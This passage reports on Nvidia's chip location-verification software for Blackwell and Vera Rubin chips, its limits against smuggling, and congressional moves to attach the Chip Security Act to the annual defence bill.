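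Voltgrid News reports that the signed statements work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and that a well-resourced adversary might still fake a chip's location. Smugglers may not need to fake the location if they can leave the software off. The missing reports would alert Nvidia that a chip had disappeared but would not reveal where it was. They also would not stop the chip from working, which only a licence check could do.

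Congress may soon require some form of tracking for AI chips. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico as calling this a significant endorsement. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress had not yet voted on the final package. As Faisal describes the Act, the Commerce Department could require inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, so AI chips might not need new security hardware even if the Act passes.
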